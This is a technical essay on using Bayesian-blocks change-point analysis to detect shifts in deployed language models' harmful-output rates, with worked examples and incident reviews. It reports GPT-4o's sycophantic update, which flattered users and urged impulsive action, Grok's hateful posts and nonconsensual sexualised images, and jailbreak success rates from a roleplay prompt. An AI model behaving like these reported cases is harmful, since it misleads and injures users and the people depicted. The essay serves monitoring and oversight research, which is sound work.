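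The 9.5% share reported by Zhang and colleagues is harder to interpret, because a steady Poisson stream averaging five requests a second would also put about 10% of its requests into its busiest 5% of seconds. The share indicates bunching only if the traffic was much heavier than that. They attribute the weak daily cycle in volume to the platform having users all over the world, but the mix of requests may still follow a daily cycle as users on one continent go to bed and those on another wake up.

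Ramani and Tantawi (2026), in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, model requests as a Poisson process to keep the formulas simple, accepting that bursts will make real waiting times longer than predicted. An analyst counting flags per 1,000 outputs doesn't need this compromise, because request times don't affect that count if every output has the same independent chance of a flag.

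### Clock time and exposure

Suppose a service records 30 flags in 12 quiet hours and 60 in the next 12 hours, when it produces twice as many outputs. The share of flagged outputs hasn't changed. If the analyst measures length in hours, the gain from a boundary between the two halves is

$$30 \ln\frac{30}{12} + 60 \ln\frac{60}{12} - 90 \ln\frac{90}{24} = 5.10.$$

The gain exceeds the penalty, which is 4.85 for 90 flags at a 5% false-alarm probability, so the method reports a false boundary. If the analyst measures length in outputs, the busy half is twice as long as the quiet half, and the gain is zero.

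The method can miss a daily cycle in a longer record. Over a week at the same volume, each day adds 5.10 to the possible gain, but marking both the daily rise and the daily fall adds two penalties of about 5.8 each, so the method would report a single block. At about 200 flags a day, it would start to separate every day from every night.

Traffic growth is a bigger problem because it doesn't reverse every 24 hours. Daily requests on Nixon and colleagues' platform rose through mid-2025, peaked in late summer and autumn, and declined into early 2026. The daily number of flags would have followed the same course even if every model had behaved identically all year.

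Scargle and colleagues correct for variable exposure in telescopes, whose sensitivity can change during an observation. If time bin $n$ lasts $W_n$ hours and has exposure $e_n$, the expected number of events in it is $\lambda e_n W_n$, and the length of a block in the fitness formula becomes

$$T = \sum_n e_n W_n.$$

For a language model, $e_n$ can be the number of outputs checked in an hour divided by the number in the busiest hour. In the example, the 12 quiet hours have an exposure of 0.5 and count as 6 effective hours, so both halves have five flags per effective hour. Since the unit of length doesn't matter, using the number of outputs directly gives the same blocks.

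For individual events, Scargle and colleagues multiply the length of each event's cell by the exposure at that event. This shortcut works well when events arrive much faster than the exposure changes. But at 50,000 outputs a day and 5 self-harm flags per 100,000 outputs, one cell covers almost ten hours. Traffic can easily double in that time, so counting the outputs between flags is more accurate.

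Failed requests don't belong in the denominator of the flag rate. Wang and colleagues found that more than 5% of chat requests to ChatGPT failed. If an outage raised the failure rate from 5% to 50% and the company divided flags by all requests, the apparent flag rate would fall by almost half.

A rate per output also gives long and short replies equal weight. On Nixon and colleagues' platform, the median reply shrank over the year from a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 100. A short reply is probably less likely to contain something harmful, so the rate could fall as replies get shorter, even if no model becomes safer.

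### The mix of users and tasks

Let $w_g$ be the share of outputs that go to group $g$, and $p_g$ that group's flagged-output rate. The overall rate is

$$p = \sum_g w_g\,p_g,$$

which can change when the shares change, even if every group's own rate stays the same.

Suppose a role-playing app receives 10% of a model's outputs and has 140 flags per 100,000 outputs, while all other users have 20. The overall rate is 32 per 100,000. If the app becomes popular and its share doubles to 20%, the overall rate rises to 44, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed for anyone. With a long baseline and a penalty of 6, the method would report a boundary after about 300,000 outputs, or six days at 50,000 a day.

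Alibaba's traffic is concentrated enough for a few clients to shift its averages. Xiang and colleagues found that large clients behave fairly consistently apart from how many requests they send, and that changes in their volume explain much of the variation in the workload. The average prompt to one model became shorter between midnight and morning as a client that sends short prompts became busier. A client whose outputs are often flagged could change the flagged-output rate in the same way, without a model update. Traffic to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was less concentrated, but ten of its 25,913 clients still sent half the requests.

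The mix also depends on the time of day and the calendar. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. GeekWire (2025) reported that desktop use in the study centres on work and technical questions during business hours, while mobile use centres on health at all hours. One of the researchers told IBM's online magazine, IBM Think, that conversations about relationships, dating and family rose sharply on Valentine's Day. If this increase caused a one-day rise in flagged sexual content, the analyst could probably recognise the short block from its date.

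Slow changes are harder to recognise. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) describes a gradual move towards conversational, reflective and personal topics. Expansion into a new country can also change the mix of topics. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) compares India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. India had the largest share of programming conversations, and Brazil had the largest share on health and self-care.

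Groups of users can differ widely in how often they send toxic messages. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from several chatbot platforms, and 6.05% in WildChat. It flagged 3.2% of the models' replies in ShareChat and 5.18% in WildChat. The users may not account for the whole difference, because the models also differed and OpenAI may have changed its tool between the two studies.

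Attackers are a small group with a very high flag rate. If one request in 2,000 is an attempt to obtain forbidden content and a third of these attempts succeed, attackers produce about 17 flags per 100,000 outputs. In a service with an overall rate of 32 per 100,000, doubling the number of attackers would raise the rate to about 49. Attackers may also arrive together. Nixon and colleagues show that many accounts on one popular model became active around the middle of the same month, and suggest that some people may have spread requests over several accounts to get around usage limits. Those accounts may not have been malicious, but a coordinated attack could produce the same pattern.

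### How an update changes its own traffic

An update can change who uses a model. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new release can quickly redirect requests on a marketplace where customers choose among models. Suppose an update makes the model refuse more requests from the role-playing app in the example, and the app leaves as a result. The update has then caused a 38% fall in the overall rate, from 32 to 20 per 100,000, even if the model treats the remaining users exactly as before and is no safer for them.

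People who stay may change their prompts. Someone who receives a refusal may rephrase the request three times, which adds three outputs to the record and perhaps three flags on prompts. The company can also change the prompts itself. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports an experiment whose 2,059 participants didn't know that GPT-4 might rewrite their requests before the image generator DALL-E 3 received them. An update that adds a similar step changes what the model receives, even if users type the same prompts.

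If a company releases an update in stages, the overall rate may climb gradually, and Bayesian blocks will approximate the climb with steps. Scargle and colleagues say that such steps don't imply a real discontinuity.

The method reports more boundaries for a gradual rollout when there is more traffic. Suppose a company moves its users at an even pace over 14 days to a new version that raises the harassment rate from 32 to 70 per 100,000. The rate is steady for 30 days before and after the rollout. If the flags are evenly spaced and the company checks 50,000 outputs a day, the method reports one boundary, about six days into the rollout. A second boundary would add 5.3 to the fitness, less than the penalty of 6.3. At 100,000 outputs a day, the second boundary adds 10.6 against a penalty of 6.6, so the method reports boundaries near days 3 and 10. The block between them has a rate of about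 50 per 100,000, which neither version produces. At a million outputs a day, the same rollout would yield three or four boundaries.

A company that logs which version produced each output can avoid this by keeping a separate record for each version. If it assigned users to versions at random, as in a concurrent comparison, each record should have a roughly constant rate. If it first gave the new version to its own staff or to volunteers, that version's rate may drift as ordinary users join.

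### Separating the model from its traffic

Flags on user prompts can serve as a control series, which should respond to changes in the users but not to changes in the model. The analyst can build in this control by measuring block length in flagged prompts instead of outputs. Suppose 2,000 flagged prompts lead to 200 flagged replies in the first million outputs. The number of attackers per output then doubles, and another 2,000 flagged prompts lead to 200 flagged replies in the next half-million. The flag rate per output doubles, so a boundary between the two periods has a gain of 23.6 when length is measured in outputs. The gain is zero when length is measured in flagged prompts, because one in ten leads to a flagged reply in both periods.

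This control misses harm that follows an innocent prompt. It also depends heavily on the classifier. In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues found that at least one of two classifiers flagged 10.46% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.73%. Of the messages that OpenAI's tool flagged, 88.5% were sexual, so a control series based on that tool would be little use for tracking harassment. Later prompts in a conversation also respond to the model's earlier replies, including its refusals, so the opening prompt, exactly as the user typed it, is a better control.

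Keeping a separate record for each group of users prevents changes in the groups' shares of traffic from creating boundaries, but it slows detection. For example, a service might produce 50,000 outputs a day, split evenly among ten groups that each have 32 flags per 100,000 outputs. If the rate doubles in every group, detection takes about a day with the pooled record. With ten separate records, the analyst must divide the 5% false-alarm probability by ten, which raises each penalty by 2.3, and detection in any one group takes about 13 days.

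The joint version of the method, in which all the groups share boundaries, would detect a shift faster, in about two and a half days. It needs a penalty of roughly 16 because chance variation in the ten groups adds to the gain (twice the amount added approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom). On a service like Alibaba's, each of the 29 largest clients could be a group, with all other clients in one more. This grouping still doesn't account for changes within a group, as when a client launches a new product, and a new client has no earlier record for comparison. The groups should be based on something that the update can't easily alter, so the user's country is a safer choice than the topic of the conversation.

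Reweighting keeps a single rate but calculates it for a fixed mix:

$$p^{*} = \sum_g w_g^{0}\,\frac{k_g}{n_g},$$

where $w_g^{0}$ is the group's share in a reference period, and $k_g$ and $n_g$ are its current flags and outputs. When the role-playing app's share doubles, $p^{*}$ stays at 32 per 100,000. The weakness is noise in small groups. If the app's share fell from 10% to 1%, each of its flags would count ten times, with much the same effect as ten flags from one conversation. The ordinary penalty would then be too low. If the app left entirely, it would have no current rate to reweight.

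The groups and weights should come from the service itself. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), creative writing was more common among heavy users than light users of Bing Copilot, but less common among heavy users in WildChat. A correction for user activity that works on one service could therefore increase the error on another.

Sloped blocks address gradual change directly. Scargle and colleagues give formulas for blocks in which the rate changes in a straight line or exponentially:

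$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0\,[1+a(t-t_0)] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda(t) = \lambda_0\,e^{a(t-t_0)}.$$

A flat block, a rising straight-line block and another flat block could describe the staged rollout exactly. The same dynamic programme works because the total score is still the sum of the block scores. But each block now has a second unknown, $a$, so its fitness depends on where the flags fall inside it, and the analyst has to calibrate a new penalty.

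The greater danger is that a block with a sloping rate fits a real step well enough to hide it. In the earlier example, the rate rises from 2 to 3 flags per 10,000 after output 1,000,000. Two flat blocks split at the update have a gain of 6.87 over one flat block, while a single exponential block has a gain of 4.8. The difference is only 2.1, so the method would probably report a slow drift and miss the step at the update.

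Sending the model the same prompts on a schedule removes the effect of changes in users. With 5,000 ordinary prompts a day, an auditor would need about ten days to detect a doubling of the harassment rate from 32 per 100,000. If the prompts are hard enough to produce flags 5% of the time, about 320 prompts would be enough. Flag counts from a fixed set of prompts also vary slightly less than Poisson counts, because some prompts produce flags far more often than others. The usual penalty is therefore a little stricter than necessary.

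Scheduled prompts can also simplify the analysis of a staged rollout. If the provider moves whole accounts to the new version, the auditor's account switches all at once, so the flagged rate on the fixed prompts changes in a single step while the rate in overall traffic changes gradually. That step could fall on any day of the rollout.

A fixed set of prompts becomes less representative over time because it lacks new jailbreaks and new uses of the model. A provider that recognises the prompts could also train the model to handle them well. If the traffic record has a boundary but the results on the fixed prompts don't change, the mix of users may have shifted, or the update may have affected only kinds of request missing from the set.

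## Reports of real updates: what the counts showed

Toxic replies in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, became much less common after June 2023. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to OpenAI's June 27 model update. That is plausible, but WildChat's GPT-4 service stopped at about the same time, and monthly figures can't separate the two events. Still, few public records come as close to the case Bayesian blocks would have to detect, in which a live service's flagged-output rate changes at a known update.

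### WildChat and the update of June 27

According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), applications that requested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 without naming a version would move to new versions automatically on June 27. Developers could keep the March versions by naming them. WildChat contains conversations with both the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, so its GPT-3.5 service switched versions at some point.

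Evidence besides the timing also supports Zhao and colleagues' explanation. Toxic replies were more common than toxic user messages in April and May 2023, but less common after June. A change in what people asked for would probably have moved both shares in the same direction. The share of toxic replies also kept falling after GPT-4 returned in November, which makes it less likely that GPT-4's absence had caused the drop, although the service had a newer GPT-4 by then.

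A controlled comparison from the same months suggests the opposite. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent 100 sensitive questions to the March and June versions of both models and labelled the responses by hand. They then repeated the test with a popular jailbreak, a story in which the model plays an amoral chatbot. The table gives the share of questions each version answered.

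| | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain questions | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain questions | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with the jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 became much stricter, but Zhao and colleagues don't list its June version among the models in WildChat. The update could therefore have reduced toxicity there only through GPT-3.5, which hardly changed in this test. It answered two of the 100 questions before the update and eight after, a rise that could be chance. Most toxic messages in WildChat were sexual, so OpenAI may have made GPT-3.5 stricter about erotica in a way that these general questions didn't reveal.

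The suspension of the GPT-4 service, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to their budget, could also have lowered the share of toxic replies. The March version of GPT-4 handled 7.1% of all conversations in the collection, and the March version of GPT-3.5 handled 25%. If all those conversations took place before July, GPT-4 handled about 22% of the early traffic. The suspension alone would then have halved the toxic share only if GPT-4's replies were toxic about 5.5 times as often as GPT-3.5's. Chen and colleagues' results don't rule this out. In their tests, the March version of GPT-4 answered ten times as many plain questions as GPT-3.5 did, though it answered fewer with the jailbreak.

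Only the last four days of June came after the update, and GPT-4 had no traffic from July to October. In monthly averages, both events would show up as a drop between June and July.

### A proposed block analysis

Daily or hourly data could separate the two explanations. What follows is a proposal, and nobody is known to have carried it out.

WildChat averaged about 6,800 replies a day, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged roughly 350 of them. If the flags were independent, Bayesian blocks could date a halving of that rate to within a few hours. Even if clustering had inflated the gain tenfold, the method could date the change to within about a day, which should be precise enough to distinguish June 27 from the start of July.

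The analyst would make one record for the GPT-3.5 service and another for both services combined, and use flags on users' opening prompts as a control series. The three explanations predict different boundaries.

| Explanation | GPT-3.5 service alone | Both services together | Flagged opening prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update | Boundary where the June version takes over | Same boundary | No boundary |
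| Suspension of GPT-4 | No boundary | Boundary at the last GPT-4 conversation | Possible boundary at the same point |
| Different users or requests | Boundary on any date | Boundary on any date | Boundary on the same date |

People who moved to GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 became unavailable could complicate this by changing the mix of requests to GPT-3.5. The analyst could check by keeping only requests from IP addresses that used GPT-3.5 both before and after the suspension.

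The flagged rate also depends on the classifier. At least one of the two classifiers flagged 6.58% of replies, but both flagged only 2.50%, so they agreed on 38% of the flagged replies. When Zhao and colleagues read examples that only one classifier had caught, most were toxic, which suggests that each classifier misses many toxic replies that the other catches. The analyst should therefore rescore every reply with a fixed version of each classifier, to keep classifier error as constant as possible, and run Bayesian blocks separately on each set of flags. A boundary that appears in only one set might reflect a change in writing style or subject.

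Heavy users could also create a boundary. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes removing every conversation that mentions any of four characters from the game *Doki Doki Literature Club* to exclude one prolific user. Repeated prompts are also common. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a filter for repeated wording removed 768,835 of 1,016,665 English conversations from a later WildChat release. The analyst should count each flagged conversation once, then repeat the analysis without the busiest users and the most frequently copied prompts.

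The standard version of that later release, WildChat-4.8M, is no use for this purpose because it contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, *Worth the Wait?*, 2026). It covers April 2023 to July 2025 and has times to the second. The dataset's creators made it from WildChat-4.8M-Full, which also includes the 1.54 million flagged conversations, about a third of its 4.74 million. A new analysis may not exactly reproduce the original monthly figures, because the creators have since removed some users at those users' request (*The Garden of Forking Prompts*, 2026). A small group of users sent the most common jailbreak, so a few removals could make a noticeable difference.

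### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. They changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours.

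OpenAI published no count of sycophantic replies and may not have had one, because none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Suppose a judging model had checked 50,000 replies a day for sycophancy, and the update had raised the flagged share from 1% to 1.5%. With a long baseline and a penalty of 6, Bayesian blocks would have needed about 5,500 replies from the new version to detect the increase. Those would have taken less than three hours to collect, so OpenAI could have known by Friday. A test for a change at the known release date would have been even faster.

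OpenAI had no flagger for overly agreeable answers. Before the release, it tested the new version on a small group of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the user data and went ahead. Part of the training had rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. A block analysis of thumbs-down ratings might therefore have found a fall at the update, which would have looked like an improvement.

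Daily totals would also have mixed several versions of the service, because a two-day release, a new system prompt and a day-long rollback all took place within six days. To separate them afterwards, an analyst would have needed to know which model and prompt produced each reply.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

A search for shifts at unknown dates might have been more useful to Anthropic in August 2025, because the changes that caused its problems didn't look important. Users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says the company struggled to distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late that month.

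The investigation found three separate faults. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 25, a configuration error on some servers began putting Thai or Chinese characters into a few answers to English questions. New code released around the same time exposed a compiler fault that could discard the most probable next token. Anthropic deployed the main fixes between September 2 and September 12, and finished extending the routing fix to its own platforms and Google's cloud on September 16.

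The first fault became much worse on August 29, when engineers made a routine change to how requests were distributed among servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the change. A known-date test would have required someone to treat that change as an update.

Anthropic published the share of requests sent to the wrong servers, but not the share of answers that were bad as a result. None of the faults is known to have increased harmful outputs either, so the detection times here are based on invented rates of poor answers. If a flagger marked 1% of normal answers and 10% of misrouted ones as defective, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall flagged rate from 1% to 1.07%. With 50,000 checked answers a day and a penalty of 7.1, Bayesian blocks would detect the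 change in about six days, or around August 11. At the misrouting peak of 16%, the flagged rate would be 2.44%, and detection would take about half an hour.

The first estimate is probably too optimistic. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so defective answers would have clustered by user. If the clustering inflated the gain fourfold, the method would have needed about 22 days and reported the fault around August 27, no real improvement on the complaints.

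Separate records for each platform would help to identify the cause. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A rise in flagged outputs on Anthropic's own service alone would have suggested a problem with its servers rather than the model, since the model was available on all three platforms.

The stray characters would have been far easier to catch if someone had thought to look for them. If they normally appeared in one English answer per million, two in 20,000 answers would be enough for a boundary. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. Its evaluations had missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen the faults.

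### Grok's hateful posts

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code that supplied Grok's instructions restored old ones at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. Staff noticed the posts the next morning, and the update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

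xAI's statement gives no number of hateful posts, so the size of the change is unknown. It was probably large compared with the usual rate of extremist output, which is very low on other services. For example, if the flagged share had risen from one reply in 100,000 to one in 1,000, two flags in 2,000 replies would produce a gain of about 7. At 50,000 checked replies a day, that takes roughly an hour. An automatic check could have raised an alarm around midnight, while most of xAI's staff were presumably asleep.

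Two flags could also come from one persistent user, so someone would have to read them before switching off the service. A faster alarm would have saved only the hours before morning, since the chatbot stayed online until about 3 p.m. even after staff noticed the posts.

An outside auditor would have had to collect the posts as they appeared, because X deleted some of them several hours later, AFP reported in ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). An auditor who collected them the following week would have counted too few flags, with most of the missing ones from the hours that mattered most.

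### Grok's sexualised images

Much better counts exist for the flood of sexualised images from Grok half a year later, but reports link it to publicity more than to an update. On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then asked Grok to undress women and children in other people's photos. The New York Times (2026) used data from the analytics company Tweet Binder to count the images Grok posted each day. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times as many.

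Several others counted the sexualised images. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites the detection company Copyleaks. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The academic study *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) covers public conversations in which Grok generated images.

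| Reported in | Images or conversations covered | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | One day in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying | About 6,700 an hour |
| Indicator | Images that Copyleaks observed on December 31 | Sexualised without consent | About one a minute |
| The Decoder | Sample of 20,000 images | Sexualised adults or children | 12,995 (65%) |
| *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* | 50,041 public conversations | Explicit request for intimate imagery without consent, and Grok complied | 1,526 (3.05%) |

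These figures can't be combined into a single record because each uses a different definition and sample. Even similar definitions give different results. Oh's count comes to about 161,000 images a day, a third of the average daily total in the New York Times figures, whereas the Center's sample suggests nearly two-thirds. Indicator also gives Oh's figure as 6,700 a day instead of 6,700 an hour, which understates the rate by a factor of 24.

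A block analysis of images per hour would have found the surge almost immediately, as users on X did, but we would have learned little about the model from it. If 65% of Grok's images had already been sexualised before December 31, the number of sexualised images would still have risen 14-fold while the flagged-output rate stayed the same. None of these counts gives the share of images that were sexualised before the surge.

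The restriction that followed is closer to an update with a known date. According to The Decoder, X limited the feature on January 8. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that on January 9 Grok was telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate images. A daily flagged-output rate could show whether the restriction changed what Grok produced or only how much it produced. But paying users may ask for different things, so a lower rate wouldn't prove that the model had become stricter.

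*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* plots the daily share of confirmed cases next to the number of conversations, which is the kind of data this analysis needs. Its automatic detector flagged 2,643 conversations, and manual review confirmed 1,526 of them (58%). If those cases were independent and their rate rose by about 20% halfway through the record, the expected gain from adding a block would equal the penalty for it.

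Missing media could distort the result, though. The researchers found 51,477 relevant conversations but excluded 1,436 because their images or other media were no longer available. If all of those had been cases, the overall rate would be 5.8% instead of 3.05%. X may well have removed the worst images first. If it began deleting them faster on a certain date, the method could show a fall in harmful outputs when only the rate of deletion had changed.

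### Hourly checks for undisclosed changes

People discovered all these incidents by noticing the outputs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* instead looked for changes in the models, whether or not anyone had complained. It monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months, sending each endpoint the letter "x" every hour and recording the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply.

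These values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because other customers' requests affect the calculation. The software therefore averaged each token's log-probability over 24 hourly samples and compared the result with the average over the next 24:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $n$ is the number of different tokens returned and $\bar a_i$ is the average for token $i$ in each window. It reported a change if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average. A difference of 1.0 means that a typical token had become about 2.7 times more or less likely. A gradual rollout could escape this rule, since any two neighbouring days might look alike.

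The method found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected models with publicly available weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. The method found nine on 14 Fireworks endpoints and none on 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Fireworks and xAI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can calculate how many suspected changes were false alarms or how many real changes the method missed.

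A changed model isn't necessarily more harmful. In laboratory tests, the same statistic could detect a single step of fine-tuning on an ordinary conversation, which would hardly affect how often a model harasses anyone. The live rule requires a larger difference, but new hardware or software can also shift the probabilities, and the method can't distinguish those shifts from ones caused by a new model.

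Harm can also increase without triggering an alarm. If a provider removed a filter that blocks finished replies, the model's probabilities would stay the same. A fault like Anthropic's would probably go undetected too. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, an hourly check would reach a wrong server about once every five days, and one unusual sample in 24 would barely change the average.

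The alarms still give an outside auditor dates that don't depend on the flags, so the auditor can use the known-date test. Alarms are rare enough that there would be few tests to correct for. Tracking an endpoint this way costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the endpoints that responded on the OpenRouter marketplace returned the necessary probabilities.

### Shifts that nobody notices

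Incident reports cover only changes that somebody noticed and a company or journalist chose to describe. Grok's posts were public, and GPT-4o's flattery was obvious to millions of people. If a model became 10% more likely to encourage self-harm in private conversations, no user could tell from their own conversations that the rate had risen.

A smaller problem can easily go unexplained. Anthropic's first fault affected 0.8% of requests for more than three weeks, until engineers changed the distribution of requests on August 29 and made it much worse. Without that change, the company might have taken far longer to find the fault and might never have published the 0.8% figure.

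Reported cases are a poor guide to how often updates change harmful-output rates, because people are more likely to notice large rises than small ones. Suppose 100 updates raise the rate by a fifth and five raise it tenfold. If people notice one of the small rises and four of the large ones, 80% of the reported rises will be large, compared with 5% of all rises. A detector tested only on the reported cases would seem very good, because most of those rises would be easy to detect. The reports probably also omit improvements, since companies have little reason to write a postmortem when the rate falls.

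Developers may not even report that they have updated a model. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It didn't announce the April one in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it published a detailed account only after the update had gone wrong.

A fairer test of Bayesian blocks would include every update in a period chosen before anyone looked at the flags. Williams and colleagues' comparison of four successive GPT-5 models comes closer to this than any incident report, because it didn't depend on users complaining about a particular version. But its average rates for each model don't show when the flags occurred, so an outsider can't use them to check whether the method would have placed its boundaries at the updates.
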